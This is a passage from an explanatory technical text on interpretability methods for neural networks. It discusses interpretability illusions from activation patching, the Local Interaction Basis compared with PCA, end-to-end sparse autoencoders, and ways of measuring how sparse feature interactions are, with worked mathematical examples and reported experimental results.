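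Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in real models. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something away, GPT-2 small predicts that the recipient is Mary. Earlier work had found that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little to this prediction, but gradient descent found a direction among them that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Patching that direction removed an average of 46.7% of the margin by which the correct name outscores the other, while patching all 3,072 neurons in the layer slightly increased the margin. Because the layer has only 768 outputs for its 3,072 activations, at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual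 stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% (above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a layer's activations will naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a component in those dimensions. In the toy network, they remove the ignored component from $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees is right, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction fails the test too.

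That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the formula above gives the full 5 after rescaling. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because what remains of either direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$, the only direction that the output depends on. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the misleading direction in this toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions. In GPT-2, where 768 dimensions affect later layers rather than one, the test can distinguish between directions.

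Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the margin. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers this to 0.5025, the margin has halved but the model behaves as before. They prefer interchange intervention accuracy, which was only 4.2% for the direction in layer 8. They take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the same task, so one could matter without changing the answer on its own. The average margin in their experiment corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so halving it was a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' example.

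The two teams nevertheless agree about layer 8. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, found an accuracy of 4% there and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the layer's neurons carry hardly any information about the order of the names. Experimenters can check a promising direction for this problem by patching the whole layer. If patching the direction changes the output but patching the whole layer doesn't, the direction may be working through a path that the network doesn't normally use, or the layer may contain two signals that normally cancel out.

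## Ranking a layer's directions by their effect on later layers

Interventions test one unit or group of units at a time, but a claim about a basis covers a layer's whole set of directions. Every direction in a good basis should affect later layers. If one doesn't, even an accurate label for it describes something the network doesn't use. Since nobody can patch every direction in a layer, researchers compute how strongly different directions affect later layers and build the basis from the results.

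### Variance and effect

The usual way to pick a few directions out of many is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first few of these principal components gives a shorter description of the layer.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, $h_1$ with variance 9 and $h_2$ with variance 1, and the next layer computes $z = 2h_2$. The first principal component is $h_1$, which accounts for 90% of the variance. But changing $h_1$ has no effect on $z$, so keeping only this component discards everything the next layer uses.

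The variances also depend on the scale of the activations, which can be arbitrary. One could multiply $h_2$ by 10 and have the next layer compute 0.2 times the result. The network would behave exactly as before, but the variances would now be 9 and 100, and $h_2$ would be the first component.

In real models too, a direction with high variance can have little effect on predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that the first principal component of the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 small was almost exactly the direction of some extreme values at the first position in each text. When they replaced this component at all later positions with its value on a different text, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Replacing any other component among the first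 30 in the same way had a larger effect.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues, mainly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) to rank a layer's directions by their effect on later layers. The method applies two linear transformations to each layer, the first based on activations and the second on derivatives.

The first transformation starts like PCA. It subtracts each activation's average, rotates the result to the principal components, and drops components with practically no variance (below $10^{-15}$ by default). It then divides each remaining component by its standard deviation, a step known as whitening:

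$$\tilde h = D^{-1/2}\,U\,(h - \bar h).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector, the rows of $U$ are the remaining components, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. All directions now have variance 1, so variance can no longer determine the ranking.

The second transformation needs the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial g_i^{\text{next}}}{\partial \tilde h_j},$$

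where $g^{\text{next}}$ lists the features that the method has already found in the next layer. Each input $x$ has its own Jacobian. The method stacks the Jacobians of all $n$ inputs into one tall matrix, so 1,000 inputs and 60 features in the next layer would give 60,000 rows. It then takes the singular value decomposition of this matrix, which finds the direction to which the next layer responds most, then the one at right angles with the next largest response, and so on. One can get the same directions from the eigenvectors of a much smaller matrix:

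$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x) = V^\top \Lambda V.$$

The rows of $V$ are the directions. Each entry $\lambda_j$ of the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ is the squared response of the next layer's features to direction $j$, averaged over inputs. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these entries. The method drops directions for which $\lambda_j$ is near zero and scales the rest by their importance:

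$$g = \Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,\tilde h.$$

Each feature $g_j$ therefore has variance $\lambda_j$, so a ranking by variance is now also a ranking by effect.

The method works backwards from the last layer to the first, since each layer's features depend on those of the next. In the last layer it only centres the activations and rotates them to their principal components. The scaling also carries importance backwards, because a direction that drives an important feature of the next layer gets a larger $\lambda_j$ than one that drives a minor feature equally strongly in whitened terms.

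In the two-direction example, suppose both averages are zero and $z$ is the last layer. Whitening gives $\tilde h_1 = h_1/3$ and $\tilde h_2 = h_2$. Since $z = 2\tilde h_2$, the Jacobian is $(0, 2)$ on every input, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $\Lambda$ are 0 for the first direction and 4 for the second, so the method drops $h_1$. Multiplying $\tilde h_2$ by $\sqrt 4$ gives the single feature $g = 2h_2$, which is what the next layer computes.

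Derivatives alone wouldn't give a sensible ranking either. Suppose the next layer instead had two outputs, $h_1$ and $2h_2$. The raw derivatives are 1 and 2, which would put $h_2$ first. Whitening changes them to 3 and 2, which puts $h_1$ first. This ranking makes more sense because a typical change in $h_1$ moves the next layer by 3, while a typical change in $h_2$ moves it by 2.

### Weights that don't matter

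The method grew out of an argument about a network's weights rather than its activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. The loss landscape is the network's error as a function of its weights, and a degenerate direction in it is a way of changing the weights without changing the error. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how such models learn, predicts that training favours solutions with more degeneracy.

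Degeneracy can make weights misleading. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A later neuron with weights 3 and 1 on them receives the same input as one with weights 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. Nothing in the network's behaviour shows that the first neuron matters more, though someone who reads the weights 3 and 1 might conclude that it does.

To find such freedom in general, write $p = Wh$ for what the next layer receives before its nonlinear step. The derivative of an output $y$ with respect to one weight is

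$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial p_i}\,h_j.$$

This is zero on every input if $h_j$ is always zero, or if the output never responds to $p_i$. More generally, if some weighted sum of the layer's activations is always zero, the network has one free direction in its weights for each neuron in the next layer. If the output never responds to some combination of the next layer's inputs, the network has one free direction for each neuron in the current layer, at least for small changes. With 60 neurons per layer, each such sum or combination frees 60 of the 3,600 dimensions of $W$.

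LIB's first transformation removes directions along which activations never vary, and its second removes directions that don't affect later layers. Neither removes a third source of freedom that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, which arises when ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs. To justify treating activations and derivatives separately, they assume that the two are independent and that each layer's weights can be analysed on their own, and they call both assumptions strong.

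The resulting features don't depend on the layer's coordinate system. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights, the method returns the same features, apart from their signs. PCA lacks this property, as the rescaling of $h_2$ showed.

When several directions are equally important, the ranking can show which part of the activation space matters but not how to divide that part into features. In the earlier example, two neurons compute $c + k$ and $c - k$ from the amounts of cat and car in an image. If the last layer computes $c$ and $k$ and the two amounts are uncorrelated, the method recovers $c$ and $k$ when cat varies more than car. When they vary equally, every rotation of the two directions satisfies the definition, so "cat + car" and "cat − car" would be as acceptable as "cat" and "car".

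### Two small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA in small transformers that add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained five copies from different random seeds, and all five copies reached 100% accuracy. For each copy, they drew a graph of the features, with lines showing how strongly features in one layer affect those in the next.

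In the layer just before the output, PCA gave many features with no visible effect on anything later, and LIB gave none. This is only a modest advantage for LIB, because a linear map follows that layer and running PCA after the map could also avoid the problem. The middle layer is more informative because some information from earlier steps apparently remains there without affecting later ones. Among the first 25 features of each copy (125 in each basis), Bushnaq and colleagues counted those with lines coming in but none going out. They report 3 for LIB and 14 for PCA, although the PCA features they list add up to 15.

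They describe this count as a rough measure. It also somewhat favours LIB, because the lines come from an attribution method based on derivatives, and LIB selects its directions by derivatives. Deleting features is a more independent test. In that test, LIB tended to need slightly fewer features than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9%, but the difference varied a lot between seeds.

The second test used small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which show ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The networks have two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classify fewer than half of the images correctly, but they are much better at telling animals from vehicles. The total probability that a network gives to the animal classes distinguishes the two groups with an AUROC of 0.946, which means that a random animal image gets a higher total than a random vehicle image 94.6% of the time.

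With LIB, a single direction in each layer accounts for almost all of this ability. In the final layer, that direction alone had an AUROC of 0.932. PCA spread the distinction over several components.

A high AUROC supports only the input claim that the direction separates animals from vehicles. To test the direction's role in the network, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its value on each image with the average for the image's correct group, animals or vehicles. The network's accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention supplies the right answer to part of the task, so it should raise accuracy if later layers treat the direction as a signal for animal or vehicle, and would not if the direction had no such role.

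The true group explains only 54% of the direction's variance, and the rest could be noise or a second function. The size of the accuracy gain suggests that the variance the intervention removed contributed little to telling the classes apart. The network puts 88.2% of images in the right group and 47.6% in the right class, so it picks the right class for roughly 54% of the images it groups correctly. If the intervention corrected the group for every image and left the choice within each group as good as before, accuracy should reach about 54%, which is close to the measured 54.6%.

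### What average derivatives miss

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of a large one. In the earlier example, the sum of the two redundant French-detecting units is always far from the later neuron's threshold, so a small change to either unit doesn't change the output. All the derivatives are therefore zero, and LIB would drop both units even though the output depends only on them.

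Weights can behave in a similar way. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $w_1^2 w_2^2$. When both weights are zero, all second derivatives are zero, and changing either weight alone does not change the loss, but changing both together raises it.

Averaging over inputs can also hide features that are rare but have a large effect when present. If a feature has a linear effect and is uncorrelated with the others, its $\lambda$ is its variance times its squared derivative. Suppose a feature is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, and adds 10 to the next layer when present. Its variance is about 0.0001, so its $\lambda$ is about $0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01$. A feature with variance 1 and a derivative of 0.2 has a $\lambda$ of 0.04 and ranks higher, although it never has much effect on any one input. A small sample might also miss the rare feature. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq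 and colleagues computed Jacobians on 500 passages, which already took about 24 hours of GPU time.

For such cases, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for parts of a network's weights that can be removed on some inputs but not on others, instead of parts that can be removed across the whole dataset.

Relevance to the next layer can also differ from relevance to the output. For example, a direction might change a feature in the next layer only on French text, while that feature affects the output only on English text. Each step has a positive average effect, but the direction never affects the output through this feature. The method's independence assumption fails here because the two effects occur on different text.

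Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version of the method, which takes derivatives of the last layer directly and would give this direction a $\lambda$ of zero. The global version gave results similar to LIB's in one of the addition networks and a small language model. They preferred LIB because it took less computation.

These rankings all describe the network's behavior on a particular dataset. If activations never vary along a direction in that dataset, the direction could still matter on unfamiliar inputs. Weight decay, a common training technique that pushes weights towards zero, reduces this risk by shrinking weights that serve no purpose on the training data.

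### Relevance in larger dictionaries

LIB gives a layer at most as many features as it has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this limit is why LIB had no clear advantage over PCA in making language models easier to understand. An SAE's dictionary has no such limit, but rotating and rescaling the layer's activations can't produce one, so researchers need another way to measure relevance.

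The usual test evaluates the dictionary as a whole by replacing the activations $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, running the remaining layers and measuring how much the loss rises. For a language model, the loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Because the test makes a full-size change, it avoids the problem with derivatives. But it still averages over tokens, so a dictionary that leaves out a rare feature can score well.

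A small rise in loss doesn't show that every feature in the dictionary matters, because the reconstruction may also contain irrelevant activity. So it helps to measure how many features the dictionary needs to reach a given loss.

Braun and colleagues argue that standard training wastes features because it minimises

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \phi\,\|f\|_1,$$

where $\|f\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations and $\phi$ sets the penalty for using them. The first term rewards the SAE for reproducing variance, whether or not later layers use it. In the two-direction example, an SAE with room for one direction would choose $h_1$, since leaving out $h_2$ costs an average squared error of 1 and leaving out $h_1$ costs 9. The next layer would then receive nothing it can use.

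Their alternative is end-to-end training, which compares outputs instead:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1.$$

Here $y$ is the model's original prediction and $\hat y$ is its prediction after the substitution. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the example, the SAE would now select $h_2$.

A second version adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers. Braun and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on GPT-2 small, whose loss was 3.139 without any substitution. The table gives results for three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. A feature counts as in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

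| What training compares | Features active per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A rise of 0.145 in cross-entropy loss multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 0.87, so none of these dictionaries captures everything the model uses. But the standard SAE needs about twice as many active features to match the others or do slightly worse. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training, though giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data didn't noticeably improve it.

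However, the test can't settle which dictionary is right, because an end-to-end SAE trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The SAE might reach the right output by a route that the model doesn't normally take, much like the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found. As some evidence of this, the purely end-to-end SAE moved activations in later layers much further from their original values than the standard SAE did. Braun and colleagues also got quite different features when they retrained it from a different random seed. Many sets of features can therefore preserve the output about equally well, so a small rise in loss doesn't show which set is right.

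The extra term in the second version is meant to make later layers compute the output as they normally do. With this term, the later activations were about as close to the originals as with the standard SAE, and the features were similar across seeds. The second version also kept most of the reduction in active features, as the table shows. Its automated explanation scores were no lower than the standard SAE's, but Braun and colleagues computed them only on strongly activating passages, and scoring this way can miss labels that are too broad.

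The standard SAE devotes features to accurately reproducing the first principal component before layer 10, even though the model hardly uses this component after the first position. On a two-dimensional map of both dictionaries, Braun and colleagues found a region with 593 standard features whose directions point partly away from the component, and only two features from the second end-to-end version. That version reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first position, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction, but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

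## Counting the interactions between features

There are many ways to divide a layer into features, even after discarding the directions that don't affect later layers. One proposal is to choose the features that interact with as few features in the neighbouring layers as possible, a property called interaction sparsity.

Suppose two adjacent layers have 100 features each. If a feature in the second layer depends on all 100 features in the first, explaining it requires understanding the whole first layer. If it depends on only three, the explanation can name just those three. By this criterion, "cat" and "car" in the earlier example are therefore better features than the mixtures "cat + car" and "cat − car", and nobody has to judge which labels sound more natural.

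Sparse interactions might also reveal modules, which are groups of features that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. Researchers could then study each module mostly on its own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this kind of research depends on modularity, because a network can be divided into functional units only if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

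If training favours degeneracy, as singular learning theory predicts, there is also a theoretical reason to expect modules. In their paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that using the free directions in one module's weights can reduce the freedom in another module only if the two modules interact. Modular solutions should therefore have an advantage, all else being equal, but the researchers concede that most solutions with low loss might not be modular.

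### The strength of one interaction

In real networks nearly every feature has some effect on nearly every feature in the next layer, so we need to measure how strong each interaction is. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients for this in their work on the Local Interaction Basis (LIB). Let $f(x)$ be the list of a layer's features on input $x$, and let $F_i$ be the function that computes feature $i$ of the next layer from them. The attribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

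$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the layer's feature activations move in a straight line from zero to their actual values. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and multiplying it by $f_j(x)$ gives the effect of feature $j$.

For $F = z_1 z_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, the line is $z_1 = 2\alpha$, $z_2 = 3\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2 = 3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so the attribution to $z_1$ is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The derivative with respect to $z_2$ is $z_1 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1, so the attribution to $z_2$ is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The two attributions add up to 6, the value of $F$.

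Simpler measures don't add up in this way. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so ablation credits each input with 6, or 12 in total. Multiplying each input by the derivative at $(2,3)$ also gives 6 and 6. With integrated gradients, the attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the actual features and the output at a starting point called the baseline. This property, called completeness, also links the method to interventions, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. If the baseline is the layer's value on another input instead of zero, the sum is the effect of an interchange intervention on the whole layer.

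Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends the choice of integrated gradients, lists four other requirements:

- Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions.
- A feature that $F_i$ doesn't depend on should receive zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of outputs should be the weighted sum of their attributions.
- If we rotate the coordinates so that the layer's activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should receive everything.

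Without the last requirement, one could also average the derivative along certain curved paths. The post sketches a proof that adding this requirement leaves only the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that four different sets of requirements each single out the method. But these results only help someone who accepts the requirements. One reader of the post replied that we don't need completeness, and that derivatives at the baseline shouldn't matter.

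The practical argument for using integrated gradients instead of ablation is easier to accept. For two layers with $d$ features each, measuring every interaction by ablation takes about $d^2$ runs of the network, or about 590,000 runs when $d = 768$. Integrated gradients take a number of runs proportional to $d$.

The choice of baseline is still a problem, and Apollo Research says it has no principled solution. A variant of the earlier example with two redundant French detectors, $a$ and $b$, shows why the choice matters. Let a later feature equal $a + b$, capped at 1. On French text both detectors are 1, and as before, neither ablating one of them nor taking derivatives reveals the interaction. Integrated gradients give each detector 0.5, because the feature rises only along the first half of the line from the baseline.

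But a network would implement the cap with a bias, a constant that it adds before a ReLU. If we treat this constant as another input that starts at zero, the cap is $\alpha$ when $a + b$ is $2\alpha$, so the sum exceeds the cap all along the line. The constant then receives the full attribution of 1, and the detectors receive nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues treat biases as inputs in this way, which has the advantage of making a ReLU layer's derivatives the same all along the line, so a single derivative can replace the integral.

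### Averaging over a dataset

We can't tell from a single input which features a network uses. By the last requirement above, all of the attribution on one input belongs to the direction of the activation vector, so every input would have its own feature. We have to combine attributions from many inputs to find directions that the network reuses.

A plain average can hide strong interactions. Suppose that $F = z_1 z_2$ again, and that half of the inputs are $(2, 3)$ and the other half $(-2, 3)$. The attribution to $z_1$ is 3 on the first kind and −3 on the second, so its average is zero, even though $z_1$ determines the sign of the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore take the root mean square (RMS) over the $n$ inputs,

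$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2},$$

which is 3 in this example. The price is completeness, since these averaged strengths no longer add up to anything in particular. In language models some cancellation also remains. A feature can affect the next layer from several positions in the text, and the method adds up its attributions over those positions before squaring.

The result is an interaction graph. Its nodes are the features of each layer, and an edge of strength $E_{ij}$ connects each pair of features in adjacent layers.

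### Cutting edges

To see how many of these edges the network needs, Bushnaq and colleagues remove edges and check the network's performance. Cutting the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$ in the next layer takes four steps:

1. Run the network up to the first of the two layers.
2. Set feature $j$ to zero, compute the next layer, and keep only the value of feature $i$.
3. Restore feature $j$, compute the next layer again, and keep the values of all the other features.
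4. Combine the two results and run the remaining layers.

Cutting an edge is a smaller change than ablating the feature. Suppose the next layer computes $2h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 + 2h_2$. When both inputs are 1, the outputs are $(3, 3)$. Cutting the edge from $h_2$ to the first output gives $(2, 3)$, while setting $h_2$ to zero gives $(2, 1)$. To cut many edges at once, the experimenter computes each feature in the next layer with its own set of inputs zeroed, which takes at most one run per feature in that layer.

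The experimenter then sorts the edges by strength, removes the weakest first, and looks for the smallest number of edges that keeps the accuracy or loss within a set limit. A bisection search usually takes 10 to 20 trials. If half of the edges are enough, the next trial keeps a quarter, and if they aren't, it keeps three quarters. The search finds the right number only if performance declines steadily as edges are removed.

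LIB and principal component analysis both subtract the mean first, so setting one of their features to zero amounts to mean ablation. The combined activations in step 4 may still form a pattern the network never produces on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which most experiments of this kind share.

### Scoring modules

Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would measure how separate two groups of features are by counting the features that one would have to remove to disconnect them. That takes too much computation, so they use a standard modularity score based on edges instead. Let $w_{pq}$ be the weight of the edge between features $p$ and $q$, or zero if there is none. Let $k_p$ be the total weight of the edges at $p$, and $m$ the total weight of all edges. For a division into groups, the score is

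$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{p,q}\left(w_{pq} - \frac{k_p k_q}{2m}\right)\delta(p,q),$$

where $\delta(p,q)$ is 1 if $p$ and $q$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is the weight we would expect between $p$ and $q$ if edges formed at random but every feature kept its total. So $Q$ is high when groups contain more weight than chance would give them. The Leiden algorithm, a fast search method for large graphs, looks for the division with the highest score.

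Suppose two layers have two features each, and each feature connects only to its counterpart, with weight 1. Putting each connected pair in its own group gives $Q = 0.5$. If all four possible edges have weight 1, the same grouping gives $Q = 0$.

The weights are logarithms, $w_{ij} = \ln(E_{ij}/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the weakest edge that the network needed in the cutting test. Two edges of strength $10\varepsilon$ therefore count together as much as one of strength $100\varepsilon$. The logarithm comes from the argument about free directions, where, under some strong simplifying assumptions, the freedom that two modules lose through a connection grows with the logarithm of its strength.

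A high score shows that the graph has groups, but the groups may not mean anything. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) checks whether its groups are meaningful. It sorts 1,536 dictionary features into 73 clusters by a different measure of interaction, then shows a judge the text explanations of a few features from one cluster. The judge has to pick another member of that cluster out of five candidates.

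### From four interactions to two

The number of interactions depends on the basis, as a layer with two neurons shows. Let the next layer compute

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends on both inputs, so there are four interactions. We can also describe each layer by the sum and difference of its features, which are this matrix's singular directions. Adding the outputs gives $z_1 + z_2 = 3(h_1 + h_2)$, and subtracting them gives $z_1 - z_2 = h_1 - h_2$. The output sum depends only on the input sum, and the output difference only on the input difference, so this description has only two interactions.

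If we can choose any basis in each layer, we can do the same for any sequence of invertible linear layers, whatever their weights are. So this doesn't show that the sum and the difference are the layer's real features.

Let $h_l = W_l\, h_{l-1}$ for layers $l = 1, \dots, L$, where every $W_l$ is an invertible matrix. Keep the neurons of the first layer as its features, so $g_0 = h_0$. In each later layer, define the features as

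$$g_l = (W_l W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^{-1} h_l.$$

Substituting $h_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ gives

$$g_l = (W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^{-1}\, W_l^{-1}\, W_l\, h_{l-1} = (W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^{-1} h_{l-1} = g_{l-1}.$$

Every feature now depends on exactly one feature in the layer before. This is the minimum, since a feature that depended on nothing would be constant. The same steps work starting from $g_0 = R\,h_0$ for any invertible matrix $R$, so infinitely many bases reach this minimum, including one with "cat + car" and "cat − car" as features. A low count in a linear network is therefore not evidence for any particular one of these bases.

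Bushnaq and colleagues prove a related result for LIB. In a deep linear network, LIB makes the features of every layer identical to the principal components of the final layer. They regard this as a strength, since linear layers pass information along without computing anything new. That description of the network seems right, but LIB's own rules determine which features it finds, since countless other sets of features would have the same number of interactions.

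So a count can distinguish between bases only if we can't freely choose each basis to undo the weights. We could, for example, allow only directions at right angles to each other. This changes nothing for a single pair of layers, because the singular directions are already at right angles, but it starts to matter when a third layer follows. Suppose that after the matrix above, a second matrix leaves the first neuron unchanged and triples the second. The first matrix has just two interactions only if the middle layer's basis is the sum and difference, and the second has just two only if that basis is the individual neurons. The middle layer can't use both bases, so the two steps together need at least five interactions instead of four.

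Nonlinearities can have the same effect. One ReLU layer is not enough, because we can choose the weighted sums that enter the ReLUs as the previous layer's features, and each output then depends on only one of them. This no longer works with two ReLU layers. Let $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(p_1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(p_2)$, and let the next layer compute $\text{ReLU}(2h_1 - h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2h_2 - h_1)$. Choosing $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the middle features gives two interactions in the first step and four in the second, while choosing $2h_1 - h_2$ and $2h_2 - h_1$ gives four and then two. No other choice gives fewer than six in total, so we can move interactions between the steps but can't reduce their total.

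### LIB against principal components

Real networks have many nonlinear layers, and LIB can't always use the basis that gives the lowest count, so its interactions might or might not be sparser than PCA's in an experiment. Bushnaq and colleagues expected them to be sparser because LIB aligns each layer with the singular directions of its derivatives. On a single input, this alignment always gives the sparsest interactions, but they have no proof that it does so over a dataset.

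They compared the two bases on the networks from the previous section and on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on simple stories. Most of these networks are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and MLP layers apply ordinary neurons at each position.

| Network | Limit | Which basis needed fewer edges |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, attention layer | Accuracy above 99.9% | LIB in all five copies |
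| Addition, MLP layer | Accuracy above 99.9% | LIB in three copies, PCA in two |
| CIFAR-10, every layer | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original | LIB in all five copies |
| GPT-2 small | Rise in loss below 0.1 | LIB by a little in some early attention layers and most MLP layers |
| TinyStories-1M | Rise in loss below 0.1 | LIB in the attention and MLP layers |

The addition networks give only modest support to LIB. If the two bases were equally good, LIB would still win in all five copies about 3% of the time, and winning in three of five is no evidence that it is better. The edge counts are small, though. In one copy, LIB needed 133 across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer.

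Sparser interactions also didn't make the features of these networks easier to understand. The networks solve the task by representing the two numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a clean feature should contain a single frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in one frequency. Across the five copies, LIB had 74 such features and PCA had 68. LIB's lead came from one copy, where it had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four, the counts were equal or PCA had slightly more.

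Since each frequency should have its own features, these networks can also be used to test the module search. In one copy, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies. But that copy was the simplest of the five, and the researchers had also adjusted a setting that controls the size of the modules. The modules in the other copies were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the search doesn't work reliably.

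The CIFAR-10 networks are the best case for LIB. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of every copy, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep the accuracy. Between the two hidden layers, that is less than 1% of the 3,600 possible edges. But these are very simple networks with low accuracy.

In GPT-2 small, 80% to 95% of the edges could be removed in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. With 768 features on each side, removing 90% of the edges would still leave about 59,000, or 77 per feature. A rise of 0.1 is considerable, since it lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues call the 0.1 limit arbitrary and use it only to compare the two bases.

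Only a few parts of the GPT-2 graph were interpretable. The first four LIB features track a token's position in the text, which explains about 97% of their variance. The first two connect to most of the features that come out of the attention layer, as expected, because attention often depends on position. The other edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret, and examining the features themselves helped little. One feature was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames starting with H, but neither pattern explained its intermediate activations.

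LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, either because the model is smaller or because the researchers computed the basis from much more data. They didn't try more data on GPT-2. They thought that even if it let them remove 90% of the edges instead of 80%, the graph would still be too dense to be useful.

### What an edge count depends on

The researchers report that other limits gave similar results for the addition networks, but in general the choice of limit can change which basis looks sparser. Suppose one basis needs 100 edges to keep the rise in loss below 0.1 and 5,000 to keep it below 0.01, while another needs 300 and 1,000. The first is sparser under the loose limit, but the second is sparser under the strict one. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, avoid choosing a limit. They rank edges by the same RMS of integrated gradients and remove them in much the same way, but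 measure how far the model's predictions move from those of the original model at many edge counts. Their score is the area under the curve of this change plotted against edge count, and a smaller area means sparser interactions.

The number of possible edges also matters when two bases differ in size. Fillingham and colleagues report both the area and the area divided by the number of possible edges, because either measure alone can mislead. A small set of densely connected features can do well on the first measure just because it is small. Adding features that are never active improves the second, because it adds possible edges that aren't needed.

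The way an analyst divides the network into layers also affects the count. Layer norm, a rescaling step in GPT-2, divides every activation by a quantity that depends on all of them, so each output depends on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues split this step into one that computes the variance as a separate feature and one that divides the other features by it. For 768 activations, this replaces about 590,000 interactions with about 3,000, though the network computes the same thing.

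If an edge's strength is a poor guide to its importance, the procedure removes an edge the network needs while keeping others it could do without. This can easily happen with rare interactions, because averaging over inputs hides them, as it does in LIB's ranking of directions. The number of edges the search finds is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, since a better ranking could find a smaller set.

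Work on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, suggests that this problem occurs in practice. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) compared a greedy selection of edges with an optimisation method. The optimisation found sets of edges with clearly higher total scores, but the resulting circuits were not significantly more faithful to the model. The scores therefore seem to differ from the edges' true importance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for smaller circuits by trying every subset of the edges it had selected, wherever there were few enough. On the task of predicting which of two people receives an object, a smaller subset worked just as well in five of the seven cases.

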